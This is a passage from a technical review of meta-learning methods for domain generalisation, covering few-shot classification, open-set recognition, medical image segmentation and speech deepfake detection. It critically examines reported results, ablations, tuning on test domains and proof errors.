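The main experiments use 384 dimensions and two inner steps, the values that gave the highest accuracy on the test domains. If Xiaorong Qin and colleagues chose them for that reason, the unseen domains influenced the model, just as SYN may have influenced the model in BiSDG.

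### The comparison with URL

The strongest competing method is URL, from *Universal Representation Learning from Multiple Domains for Few-shot Classification* (Li, Liu and Bilen, 2021). URL first trains a separate network on each source domain, then trains a single network to reproduce the features and predictions of all eight networks. At test time, it uses the support set to fit a linear map of the features and, like 2LM, assigns each query image to the class whose average features are most similar to the image's own. Adding the linear map to the same URL features raised average accuracy on unseen domains from 64.9% to 70.6%.

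This approach assumes, as *Universal Representations* (2022) states, that a limited number of representations is enough for visual problems. URL has no nested training problem, but unlike 2LM, it has to train eight extra networks.

The table shows the accuracy on unseen domains reported in the 2LM paper. In the last two columns, both methods also use the same test-time adapters, described below.

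| Unseen domain | Joint training | URL | 2LM | URL with adapters | 2LM with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Sign | 51.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| MSCOCO | 47.4 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| MNIST | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.7 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.9 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 67.7 |
| Average | 62.5 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 77.4 |

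2LM scores 0.2 points higher than URL on average, with or without adapters. With one inner step or 446 dimensions, it would have been slightly behind. Combining the published 95% margins gives a margin of about 0.8 points for the difference between the averages. This reflects only the random choice of test tasks, not variation between training runs. With adapters, 2LM scores 4.9 points higher than URL on Traffic Sign but 4.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points lower on CIFAR-100.

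The published comparison also mixes two versions of the test procedure. In the supplement to their paper on adapters, Wei-Hong Li and colleagues give results under both the older version and an updated one that changed how the benchmark shuffles images. The 2LM paper takes URL's scores from the updated version and several other methods' scores from the older one, and it does not specify which version 2LM used. In the older version, URL averaged 70.6% without adapters and 78.1% with them, which would put it ahead of 2LM in both cases.

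### Fitting adapters at test time

Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters*, proposed adapters that change the features inside the network, while URL's linear map acts only on its final output. If a convolutional layer turns its input $h$ into $f(h)$, the adapted layer computes

$$f(h)+\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small matrix applied at every position in the image. The network itself stays frozen. For each task, 40 gradient steps on the support set fit the adapters and a linear map of the final features, which together add 13% to the number of parameters.

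Adapters raised the accuracy of both URL and 2LM by 8 points on unseen domains, with most of the gain coming from Traffic Sign. The benefit depends on the number of target labels. In the older version of the test, adapters improved URL by 7.5 points in the standard tasks, by 6.2 points with five images per class, and by only 1 point in five-way tasks with one image per class.

With adapters, the way the network was trained on the source domains matters much less. These averages on unseen domains also come from the older version:

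| Source training | Without adapters | With adapters |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet alone | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Eight domains jointly | 63.1% | 74.4% |
| URL | 70.6% | 78.1% |

URL's lead over the network trained on ImageNet alone shrinks from 10 points to 0.5, and joint training performs worse than both. ImageNet may be an unusually good source here, because MSCOCO and both CIFAR datasets also consist largely of photographs of everyday objects.

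The same paper reproduces an earlier comparison that tests nested training more directly. All models were trained only on ImageNet and tested on nine other datasets. A first-order version of MAML that starts its classifier from class averages reached 58.4%, fine-tuning an ordinary network reached 58.2%, and the frozen network with adapters reached 71.9%. In this comparison, training the starting point for fast adaptation barely helped, while the choice of what to adapt made a large difference.

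Wei-Hong Li and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for unseen domains than for seen ones. This is reasonable if users know whether their domain is new, but some later work makes finer distinctions. *Mind the Gap Between Prototypes and Images in Cross-domain Finetuning* (2024) introduced CoPA, which also fine-tunes on the support set and can use adapters. In its adapter experiments on Meta-Dataset, the learning rate for the feature transformations is five times higher for traffic signs, MNIST and the CIFAR collections than for everything else, including MSCOCO, which is also unseen. A user with a new domain could not know which rate to choose. The paper also reports that the original adapters took about 30 seconds per iteration, so CoPA uses them in only two of the network's four blocks.

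### DGS-MAML

Anjum, Stockman and colleagues (2025) returned to MAML in *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms*, with a method called DGS-MAML. In each experiment, they trained and tested it on different classes from the same collection (Mini-ImageNet, Omniglot, or images of two or three MNIST digits), so despite the paper's title, they did not test it on unseen domains.

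The reference to domain generalisation comes from the loss, which they took from *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2023), a single-level method for unseen domains. They use it at both levels of *Sharp-MAML* (2022), a version of MAML that looks for flat regions of the loss. If $g$ is the gradient of a task's loss $L$ at the weights $\theta$, the new loss is

$$L(\theta)+L\Big(\theta+\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\|g\|}-\delta\Big)g\Big).$$

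For small steps, the method encourages similar gradients at two nearby points. Both terms use the same images, so the gradients come from one task, whereas Fish matches gradients from different domains.

The results on Mini-ImageNet, with five classes per task, are below.

| Method | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.6% | 57.3% |
| Sharp-MAML | 45.1% | 57.6% |
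| DGS-MAML | 46.7% | 63.6% |

Anjum and colleagues report the best value of $\delta$ for each result and give no error margins. With five images per class, the choice of $\delta$ makes little difference, because all five values in their ablation gave at least 61.3%. With one image per class, seven of the eight values gave between 44.8% and 45.5%, about the same as Sharp-MAML, and only $\delta=2$ did clearly better. At that setting, with $\alpha=0.05$, the factor in brackets is negative whenever the gradient is longer than 0.025. The second term then measures the loss after a step downhill, much like MAML's inner step, although the search for flat regions requires a step uphill. On the other three collections, DGS-MAML beat Sharp-MAML by at most 0.4 points.

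The paper also claims a faster convergence rate than Sharp-MAML's, but its proof does not establish this. The proof replaces the negative term, which measures how much each step reduces the loss, with a positive one, so the resulting inequality no longer limits the size of the gradients.

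## Unknown classes and the choice of held-out domain, 2021 to 2026

Most of the methods described so far assume that the target domain contains the same classes as the sources. In practice, it may also contain new ones. A diagnostic model at a new hospital, for example, may be given cases of diseases too rare to have appeared in its training data, and it should flag them as unfamiliar instead of assigning them to a known class. In open-set domain generalisation, the model has to classify examples from known classes in a new domain and reject those from unknown classes.

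The bi-level methods for this task build on MLDG, which takes a step on one part of the source data and evaluates the result on another. They differ in how they form the two parts. MEDIC (2023) splits the data by class as well as by domain, EBiL-HaDS (2024) builds the split around the domain where the model seems least reliable, and two later methods separate correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. Splitting by both class and domain raised scores by about 3 points in a controlled comparison. The evidence that choosing the domain by reliability helps is weaker, and the published algorithm for EBiL-HaDS does not solve the nested problem stated in its paper.

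### Accuracy, H-score and OSCR

An open-set model predicts a class and a confidence for each image, and rejects the image if the confidence is below a threshold. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates such models with three measures, the simplest of which is accuracy on the known classes with no images rejected.

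The H-score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracies on known and unknown classes, where an image from an unknown class counts as correct if the model rejects it. A model with 90% accuracy on known classes and 50% on unknown ones has an H-score of 64%, while one with 70% on both has an H-score of 70%. The score depends on the rejection threshold, which researchers have to set on source data, and with a threshold that suits photographs, the model may reject most sketches.

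The third measure, the open-set classification rate (OSCR), avoids this problem by using every possible threshold. For each one, it compares the share of known images that the model accepts and classifies correctly with the share of unknown images that it wrongly accepts. OSCR is the area under the resulting curve. If $x$ is a random known image with label $y$, $x'$ a random unknown image, $\hat y$ the predicted class and $s$ the confidence, this area equals

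$$\text{OSCR}=\Pr\big(\hat y(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ s(x)>s(x')\big).$$

OSCR therefore cannot exceed accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy has an OSCR of 90% if its confidence separates known from unknown images perfectly, and 45% if its confidence carries no information. A higher OSCR can come from better classification, better rejection of unknown images, or both.

The usual tests hold out one domain at a time and also remove some classes from training. On PACS, the only unknown class is "person", so the test measures little more than how well a model rejects pictures of people. OfficeHome has 35 known and 30 unknown classes. Digits-DG has 48,000 images from MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN, with the digits 0 to 5 known and 6 to 9 unknown. Models can train on three of its domains, whereas the single-source Digits benchmark allows only one.

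### Splitting by class and domain

In 2021, Shu and colleagues proposed DAML, which combines meta-learning with augmented source domains. Their sources did not all contain the same classes. The MEDIC researchers later gave every source the same known classes so that rejecting unknown classes would affect the results more. Under this protocol, *Advancing Open-Set Domain Generalization Using Evidential Bi-Level Hardest Domain Scheduler* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports an OSCR of 73.7% for DAML on PACS with ResNet-18, compared with 70.3% for pooled training and 74.7% for MLDG. DAML's additions to meta-learning therefore brought no advantage in this comparison.

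MEDIC addresses a problem with one-vs-all classifiers, which decide separately for each known class, such as "dog", whether an image belongs to it. The positive examples come from one class and the negatives from all the others, so the negatives are far more varied. Xiran Wang and colleagues argue that this moves the boundary too close to the positive examples, so the model rejects known classes that appear in a new style. On PACS sketches, average confidence after pooled training was 75.6% for positive answers and 84.3% for negative ones. After training with MEDIC, both were about 82%.

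MEDIC takes two source domains, $a$ and $b$, and divides the known classes into two groups, 1 and 2. The virtual step uses group 1 from domain $a$ and group 2 from domain $b$, and the remaining two combinations are held out:

$$\min_w\;L_{a1}(w)+L_{b2}(w)+\beta\big[L_{a2}(w')+L_{b1}(w')\big],\qquad w'=w-\alpha\nabla\big(L_{a1}+L_{b2}\big)(w).$$

For example, the step might use photographs of dogs and sketches of houses, and hold out photographs of houses and sketches of dogs. To first order, this rewards similar gradients between each set used in the step and each held-out set. Every such pair shares either a domain or a group of classes, but not both.

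The crossed split should also help more directly, by reversing the relation between style and class, which a split by domain alone never does. In the virtual step, every pencil drawing shows a house, so the network can lower its loss by treating pencil lines as a sign of a house. This shortcut raises the loss in the held-out part, where every pencil drawing shows a dog.

### More tasks and a few steps

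The 2026 paper extends MEDIC to MEDIC++. The new method divides both the domains and the classes into three parts, which gives nine tasks, and takes three ordinary gradient steps, each on three randomly chosen tasks. It then moves the original weights part of the way towards the weights reached after those steps, as Fish does. MEDIC++ can also put easily confused classes into different tasks.

Splitting the nine tasks into three steps matches the gradients of 27 of the 36 pairs of tasks, because gradients are matched only between tasks in different steps. On PACS with ResNet-50, OSCR was 81.7% with all nine tasks in one step, 85.2% with three steps and 77.3% with nine. Xiran Wang and colleagues attribute the drop at nine steps to batch normalisation, which rescales features by the mean and spread of each batch. If a batch contains only a few classes, the rescaling removes some of the differences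 between those classes and the rest.

Their most useful ablation for judging the split keeps the three-step procedure and changes only how it divides the data. All the versions below use the same number of images per update and the one-vs-all classifiers.

| Training on PACS | Accuracy | OSCR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 87.4% | 81.0% |
| Pooled, with equal sampling of domains and classes | 89.5% | 82.2% |
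| Steps on random parts of the data | 88.3% | 81.8% |
| Steps on different domains | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Steps on different classes | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Steps on different domains and classes | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| The same, with confusable classes in different steps | 91.1% | 85.2% |

Splitting by domain alone, as MLDG and Fish do, was no better than splitting at random. Splitting by both domain and class raised OSCR by 2.9 points over random splitting and by 2.5 over pooled training with balanced sampling. The paper gives no error margins, but the accuracies show a similar pattern. The benefit depends on the optimiser. With a MAML-style update, OSCR was 81.7% when splitting at random, 80.3% by domain, 75.5% by class and 82.4% by both.

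The same paper tests two cases where the sources contain less information. In the first, each source had four known classes and any two sources shared only two of them, which is closer to DAML's original setting. Pooled training reached an OSCR of 70.1%, MLDG 76.4% and MEDIC++ 78.4%. MLDG's gain over pooled training was much larger than when the sources shared all their classes, perhaps because pooled training can use a domain's style to narrow down the possible classes. In the second, the models trained on a single source, so the data could be split only by class. Pooled training reached 50.2%, MEDIC 62.1% and MEDIC++ 64.2%.

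MEDIC++ also did well without unknown classes. Under the DomainBed protocol, it averaged 65.1% on the five main datasets, compared with 63.6% for MLDG and 63.3% for pooled training, although it trained three times as long on DomainNet. With one-vs-all classifiers, a different optimiser and its own settings, it reached 67.4%. The baselines did not get the same changes, so this larger lead is weaker evidence of the split's effect.

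The theory in the paper is less convincing. Xiran Wang and colleagues claim to show that a sequence of steps matches gradients for every order of the tasks, whereas earlier analyses had shown this only on average over orders. They confuse the gradient at a later point on the path with the derivative of the later loss with respect to the starting point, so the average over orders is still necessary. In the one-parameter example from the first section, the held-out gradient after a step of size 0.1 is 3.3, but their formula gives 3.0 because the derivative of the two gradients' product happens to be zero at the starting point.

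### Choosing the least reliable domain

MEDIC originally went through the source domains in a fixed order. Kunyu Peng and colleagues asked whether a model would learn more if the split depended on its current weaknesses. Their method, EBiL-HaDS (evidential bi-level hardest domain scheduler), needs a reliable measure of confidence, a second network that learns to predict it, and a rule for choosing a domain.

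The confidence comes from evidential learning, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_c\ge0$ for each class $c$. The probability of class $c$ and the loss for an image with label $y$ are

$$p_c=\frac{e_c+1}{S},\qquad \ell=\log S-\log(e_y+1),\qquad S=\sum_k(e_k+1).$$

With six known classes, an image that provides 24 units of evidence for "dog" and none for any other class gets a "dog" probability of $25/30$, or 83%. With 4 units, the probability is 50%, and with no evidence, every class gets one sixth. Ideally, an image of an unknown class provides little evidence for any known class.

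EBiL-HaDS computes the evidence in two branches that share the main network's features. To make the branches rely on different cues, it rewards a large distance between the distributions of their outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[K(z_1,z_1')]+\mathbb{E}[K(z_2,z_2')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[K(z_1,z_2)].$$

The kernel $K$ is near 1 for similar outputs and near 0 for very different ones. A prime marks a second image from the same branch. The expression is large when outputs resemble others from their own branch but not outputs from the other branch. The final confidence is the average over the two branches' classifiers.

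A second network, the follower, has the same architecture as the main one but outputs a single number, its prediction of the main network's confidence in an image. Kunyu Peng and colleagues call this number the image's reliability. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose two known classes at random, such as dog and horse.
2. Average the follower's output over images of each chosen class in each source domain, and score the domain by its less reliable class. Adjust the score so that domains chosen often before become less likely.
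3. Select the domain with the lowest score, for example sketches.
4. Use sketches of the other classes, together with dogs and horses from the other domains, for the first update.
5. Hold out the sketches of dogs and horses, together with the other classes from the other domains, for the second.

The method uses the hardest domain in both parts, with different classes in each, so it never holds out a whole domain. The choice of domain therefore determines which combinations of style and class the model trains on first.

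The follower's output also weights each image in the classification loss. Images with low reliability count for less, which partly works against the aim of concentrating on difficult domains.

### The stated problem and the published algorithm

The paper states a nested problem of the general form given in the first section. The outer variables are the main network's weights and the inner variables are the follower's. The inner loss $G$ is the squared error of the follower's predictions, and the outer loss $F$ combines the weighted classification loss with the evidential loss. Solving this problem would require fitting the follower to the current main network, then differentiating through that fit.

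The published algorithm instead adds $F$ and $G$ and updates both networks from the sum, first on one part of the data and then on both parts together. In this joint training, the follower can also reduce $F$ directly by giving every image a smaller weight. $G$ would do little to prevent this, because its weight in the sum is 0.0001. For an image with a classification loss of 0.5 and a main-network confidence of 0.8, the follower's best output $r$ minimises $0.5r+0.0001(r-0.8)^2$, which gives about $-2{,}500$. Since the method works, the code probably blocks gradients from the classification loss to the follower, although the algorithm does not mention this. The follower would then track the main network's confidence, but the main network would still receive no nested gradient.

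Solving the inner problem exactly might not help. A perfectly fitted follower would reproduce the main network's confidence on every training image, so the scheduler could use that confidence directly. When Kunyu Peng and colleagues did this on Digits-DG, OSCR fell from 75.9% to 72.6%. If the follower is useful, it must be because it differs from the exact solution. It may, for example, smooth out sudden changes in confidence.

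### Results for EBiL-HaDS

The table shows average OSCR on unseen domains. For MEDIC and EBiL-HaDS, the confidence comes from one-vs-all classifiers. A dash means the papers discussed here give no result.

| Benchmark | Network | Pooled training | MLDG | MEDIC | MEDIC++ | EBiL-HaDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 77.9 | – | 80.3 |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
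| PACS | ResNet-152 | – | 81.0 | 78.4 | – | 86.3 |
| Digits-DG | Small convolutional network | 66.0 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-18 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 61.6 | – | 64.5 |
| DomainNet | ResNet-50 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 48.1 | – |

EBiL-HaDS beat MEDIC on every benchmark where both have results. It also scored higher than MEDIC++ on PACS and Digits-DG, although the 2026 paper leaves EBiL-HaDS out of its tables. On OfficeHome, MEDIC was only 0.6 points better than pooled training, and MLDG was worse than pooled training.

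Part of EBiL-HaDS's gain in OSCR comes from classifying the known classes more accurately. On Digits-DG, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.0%. OSCR divided by accuracy is roughly how often a correctly classified known image gets a higher confidence than an unknown one, and this rose only from 85% to 87%. Accuracy therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the OSCR gain on Digits-DG, compared with about two-fifths on PACS with ResNet-18.

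The ablations on Digits-DG show an unusual pattern:

| Training | OSCR |
|---|---|
| Fixed order of domains (MEDIC) | 71.2% |
| Random order | 71.2% |
| Scheduler without the evidential loss | 72.4% |
| Evidential loss with a fixed order | 72.0% |
| Scheduler choosing the most reliable domain | 71.8% |
| Main network's own confidence instead of the follower's | 72.6% |
| Without the reward for different branches | 72.8% |
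| Full method | 75.9% |

Fixed and random orders did equally well, so varying the order is not enough. The scheduler alone added 1.3 points and the evidential loss 0.8, but together they added 4.7. Removing any one part of the full method lowered performance by at least 3 points. The parts may depend on each other, since a scheduler needs good confidence estimates. But the same pattern could arise if the researchers had carefully tuned only the full method.

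There is some evidence of tuning on the unseen domains. Kunyu Peng and colleagues tried different numbers of layers in the two branches, compared their scores on the unseen domains, and used the best combination in their other experiments. It reached 75.9%, while the two alternatives reached 74.6% and 73.5%. They also tested different loss weights on the same domains. The targets were therefore not entirely unseen, and the gain from the choice of layers is as large as the gain from the scheduler alone.

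The paper reports no error margins, and some of its tables are inconsistent. With SYN as the target domain in Digits-DG, the main results list H-scores for EBiL-HaDS of 74.0% with the ordinary classifier and 69.9% with one-vs-all classifiers, but the ablations list 75.8% for both. The OSCR figures match, but the paper also labels the 72.0% result in two ways, once as the evidential loss without the scheduler and once as the method without the evidential loss.

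### Separating clean from mislabelled images

A scheduler based on confidence cannot easily distinguish a difficult domain from a badly labelled one. Peng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization*, therefore built benchmarks with wrong labels in the source domains. They changed 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels at random, or changed 50% while favouring changes between similar classes, such as horse and dog.

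Random label errors need not do much harm in principle. With six known classes and 50% noise, half of the dog images keep the right label and each wrong label applies to only 10%. Even with 80% noise, the right label is still the most common, at 20% against 16% for each of the others. With unlimited data, the best classifier would therefore be the same as with clean labels, but a network trained on a few thousand images can memorise the errors.

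HyProMeta computes an average feature vector, or prototype, for each class in each domain. It treats an image as clean if its distance from its class's prototype is below the most common distance, and gives all other images the label of the nearest prototype. Many images fail this test even when every label is right, although relabelling may return the original label. The first update uses clean and relabelled images from one domain, and the second adds clean images from two domains. HyProMeta also blends pairs of images from different classes, replaces part of each blend with a learned pattern, and trains the model to put the result in an additional "unknown" class.

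The prototypes lie in hyperbolic space, represented as a ball in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. With the published curvature of $2\times10^{-5}$, the ball has a radius of about 224. Apart from a constant factor, distances between feature vectors of norm 20 differ from Euclidean distances by less than 1%, so the curvature can matter only if the features have much larger norms.

Peng, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EReLiFM*, replaced the prototypes with the history of each image's loss. A network trains on all the data for ten epochs, and clustering then separates images with low losses, which are probably clean, from the rest. A generative model learns typical differences between clean images of different domains or classes. Adding a domain difference to an image changes its style but keeps its class, while adding a class difference creates an example for the "unknown" class.

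EReLiFM trains first on the clean and generated images, then on the suspect ones, for which it uses both the original label and the class the model predicts. The held-out part thus simulates unreliable labels, and only the generated images simulate a change of domain. The generative model adds about 130 million parameters during training but none at test time.

The table gives average OSCR in per cent, with ResNet-18 on PACS and a small convolutional network on Digits-DG.

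| Benchmark | Wrong labels | MLDG | MEDIC | EBiL-HaDS | HyProMeta | EReLiFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 20% random | 42.5 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 48.2 | 61.9 |
| | 50% random | 39.2 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 53.0 |
| | 80% random | 13.3 | 11.2 | 18.1 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| | 50% similar classes | 29.6 | 23.9 | 25.1 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| Digits-DG | 20% random | 49.9 | 6.8 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 61.3 |
| | 50% random | 32.3 | 5.3 | 28.4 | 44.1 | 47.2 |
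| | 80% random | 9.0 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| | 50% similar classes | 41.6 | 7.0 | 41.4 | 48.8 | 51.0 |

With 20% label noise on PACS, EBiL-HaDS's lead over MEDIC shrank from 2.4 points to 0.4. On Digits-DG, MEDIC's accuracy fell to 20%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. The HyProMeta paper concludes that MEDIC depends heavily on good labels, especially with small datasets and networks. But EBiL-HaDS uses the same kind of split and kept an accuracy of 64% on Digits-DG, so a failed training run or unsuitable settings may be a better explanation.

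The ablations support both newer methods. With 20% noise on PACS, HyProMeta's OSCR fell from 48.2% to 40.6% without the prototype-based meta-learning and to 42.0% without the artificial unknown class. Either part alone was slightly worse than MLDG. Kunyu Peng and colleagues tested EReLiFM on two Digits-DG targets with 50% noise. Leaving out the generated differences lowered OSCR from 69.9% to 58.9% on MNIST and from 39.6% to 33.2% on SYN. Neither paper includes an ablation that removes only the two-stage update, so it is unclear whether the meta-learning itself helps.

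The size of the gains over earlier methods is also uncertain because the baseline results are odd. In tests using a vision transformer (a larger and more recent type of network) with photographs as the target domain, MLDG's accuracy fell from 99.2% with correct labels to 66.2% with 20% label noise, but was slightly higher, at 67.3%, with 50% noise. All 14 methods before EReLiFM scored between 62.7% and 68.9% with 20% noise, and several stayed near 68% with 50%. Random errors should do more harm as they become more common. The similar scores across methods suggest another problem, such as a systematic error in the labels of one or two classes. EReLiFM reached 94.3% in the same test with 20% noise, so either it overcame this problem or its setup differed. Neither paper includes plain pooled training, which would have helped to find the cause.

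Some of the EReLiFM scores cannot be right. With 80% noise and the transformer, the paper reports an OSCR of 54.2% on photographs but an accuracy of only 44.6%, although OSCR by definition cannot exceed accuracy. With 20% noise and ResNet-18, it reports 65.39% for both measures on cartoons. The two could only be equal if every correctly classified cartoon received a higher confidence than every picture of a person, so a copying error is more likely, and it would inflate the 61.9% average. On TerraIncognita, EReLiFM beat HyProMeta at every noise level, but its OSCR was higher with 50% and 80% wrong labels (33.5% and 32.4%) than with 20% (30.3%). Differences of a few points between the methods on that dataset may therefore be due to chance.

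## Simulated and real shifts in medical images and speech, 2019 to 2026

MLDG and its successors rely on the assumption that holding out a source domain imitates the change that occurs when a model is in use. Medical scans and fake speech are better tests of this assumption than photographs and sketches, because hospitals, scanners and speech generators do change after a model is deployed. On scans from unseen hospitals, nested methods beat pooled training by about 1 to 2 points. On speech, plain MLDG did slightly worse than pooled training with 12 source domains and slightly better with 22, while a version that corrects conflicting gradients did clearly better in both cases. The evidence is thin because the hospital studies cover only four and six sites, and some held-out domains differ little from the training domains.

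### Brain scans from four clinics

Dou and colleagues tested MASF, which aligns and clusters features after a virtual step, on MRI brain scans from four clinical centres, A to D. The network labels each pixel as grey matter, white matter, cerebrospinal fluid or background. They measured its performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. A prediction that covers 90% of a region and nothing outside it scores about 95%.

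With each centre in turn as the target, pooled training on the other three averaged 90.6% and MASF averaged 91.4%. MASF's gain was 0.7 points at centre A, 1.3 at B, 0.2 at C and 0.9 at D. The paper reports no error margins for these scores and no results here without the virtual step, so only the PACS ablation separates the effect of the nesting from that of the new losses.

Models trained on a single centre in the same experiment show that some pairs of centres differ much more than others. A model trained on A alone scored within 1.2 points of pooled training at C, but 5.4 points below it at B and 12.3 points below it at D. Training on A and holding out C therefore simulates a much smaller shift than the one from A to D.

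When D is the target, having one similar source matters more than the training method. A model trained on B alone scored 88.4% at D, almost the same as the 88.6% from pooling A, B and C. Training on A alone gave 76.3%, and training on C alone gave 73.5%. A model trained on D itself reached 94.3%, and MASF closed about a sixth of the gap between pooled training and that model.

### Prostate scans from six sites

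*Shape-aware Meta-learning for Generalizing Prostate MRI Segmentation to Unseen Domains* (Liu, Dou and Heng, 2020) used 116 prostate scans from six sites, with 12 to 30 from each. The sites differ in scanner manufacturer, magnetic field strength, resolution and receiving coil type. Each training round takes a virtual step on two sites and holds out a third site.

Segmentation models often miss part of the organ or blur its edge at a new site, so the method, SAML, adds two losses after the virtual step. One penalises irregular shapes. For a region with perimeter $P$ and area $A$, it is

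$$\frac{P^2}{4\pi A},$$

which equals 1 for a circle and 1.34 for a half circle. A prediction that misses half of a round prostate therefore has a higher loss, whichever scanner made the image. The other loss pulls together the features of the organ's edge from all sites and separates them from those of the background just outside it.

| Training | Average Dice score on unseen sites |
|---|---|
| Pooled | 85.5% |
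| Pooled, with heavy augmentation (BigAug) | 86.2% |
| Virtual step with the segmentation loss only | 86.2% |
| MASF | 86.6% |
| Virtual step with the shape loss | 86.9% |
| Virtual step with the edge loss | 87.1% |
| SAML | 87.7% |

The virtual step alone improved results by 0.7 points on average and by 0.5 to 0.9 at each site. This consistency is some of the better evidence for nesting, although heavy augmentation gained as much without nesting. The two new losses added another 1.4 points, but Liu and colleagues did not test them without the virtual step. They report that SAML beat pooled training for every number of source sites from one to five. With one source site, there is no other site to hold out, so the gain in that case cannot come from simulating a change of site.

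SAML helped least at site C, where pooled training on other hospitals' scans fell furthest behind a local model. The local model, trained on other scans from the same site, reached 88.3%, compared with 82.9% for pooled training and 84.4% for SAML. The comparison is approximate because the researchers excluded some outlying scans from the local tests. At the three smallest sites, pooled training beat the local model, which had too few scans to learn from.

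The test was also easier than clinical use. Liu and colleagues kept only the slices of each scan that contain the prostate, whereas a hospital would first have to find those slices. They also normalised features with statistics from the test images, so the model used unlabelled target data.

A rough calculation puts SAML's gain at a seventh hospital between 0.6 and 3.7 points with 95% probability, assuming that the six sites are a random sample of hospitals and their results are independent. For MASF's four brain-scan centres, the same calculation gives a range from a 0.8-point loss to a 2.4-point gain. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the models tested at different sites share most of their training data, and hospitals that publish scans are not a random sample.

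The baseline matters here as much as it did in DomainBed. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) tested non-nested methods on prostate scans partly from the same public collections. Its pooled baseline, with strong augmentation, scored 83.0% with a standard error of 0.7, and seven specialised methods scored between 82.1% and 84.1%. The widely used nnU-Net, with its default network and augmentation, scored 71.6%. Choosing the network and augmentation carefully therefore raised the score far more than any of the seven methods did. The paper's own method, which adds features from a frozen network trained on synthetic scans, reached 84.7%.

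When few clinical sites are available, researchers can test more shifts by altering the data artificially. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does this with intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites, adding changes such as biased sampling. Researchers know exactly what they changed, but they still have to judge whether a new hospital would differ in the same way.

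### From one kind of scan to another

Nested methods also exist for vertebrae in CT scans and blood vessels in the retina, according to the review *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (2023). *FGML-DG* (Song, Li and colleagues, April 2026) presents a nested method to address differences between hospitals and devices, but its experiments test changes between kinds of MRI scan and between MRI and CT.

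FGML-DG trains on one kind of scan and makes surrogate domains by remapping brightness along smooth curves. It takes a step on one surrogate and evaluates the updated model on the next. It also aligns the average and spread of features across surrogates, reuses stored feature statistics, and retrains more on the surrogates where validation results are poor. Remapping brightness plausibly imitates a new MRI setting, since fluid looks dark in T1 scans and bright in T2 scans, but it does not imitate a different coil or resolution.

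FGML-DG averaged a Dice score of 69.6% on brain tumours when trained on T2 scans and tested on three other kinds of scan, against 64.8% for EGSDG, the best earlier method in the comparison. When trained on contrast-enhanced T1 scans, FGML-DG averaged 70.5% and EGSDG 70.9%. FGML-DG led by 9.4 points when trained on T2 and tested on contrast-enhanced T1, but trailed by 5.1 points in the opposite direction.

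It trailed SLAug, an augmentation method without nesting, by 3.9 points in one direction between abdominal CT and MRI scans and by 2.3 in the other. Song and colleagues suggest that averages and spreads of features cannot bridge the larger physical difference between CT and MRI. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents another method without nesting, which filters each labelled region of a source image differently and adjusts the brightness of target images. In several settings, this method matched a model trained on the target domain.

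The ablation provides little evidence that nesting helps. With T2 scans as the source, the basic meta-learning framework scored 25.3%, while MixStyle, which only mixes feature statistics, scored 54.3% in the main comparison. Adding feature alignment to the framework raised its score to 50.4%, and adding the other two parts raised it to 69.6%. No version includes these parts without the virtual step.

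### When a new attack is a new domain

A speech deepfake detector has to tell recordings of real people from synthetic or altered speech. Researchers often treat each method of making fakes, or attack type, as a domain. In *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (November 2026), Qin, Lee and colleagues checked whether a new attack type is really a new domain.

They trained a detector on one attack type at a time and tested it on the other 13. Six of the 14 types came from the ASVspoof 2019 collection and eight from ASVspoof 5. Accuracy often stayed fairly high between attacks within ASVspoof 5, but fell as low as 40.4% between the collections. Holding out an attack type may therefore simulate almost no shift. The large drops may also reflect speakers and recording conditions, which differ between the collections too.

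A second experiment compared two ways of splitting the data for MLDG. Both used attacks 7 to 9 from ASVspoof 5 for the virtual step. The first held out attacks 10 to 12 from the same collection, and the second held out attacks 4 to 6 from ASVspoof 2019. The model trained with the first split reached 67.1% accuracy on the ASVspoof 2019 development set, and the model trained with the second reached 95.0%.

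This experiment cannot establish Qin and colleagues' conclusion that a real shift between the two parts is critical. MLDG trains on the labels of its held-out part, so only the second model had learned from the collection used in the test. Pooled training on the same six attacks might do just as well. Testing both models on a third collection, with a pooled baseline for each, would separate the benefit of the split from that of the data.

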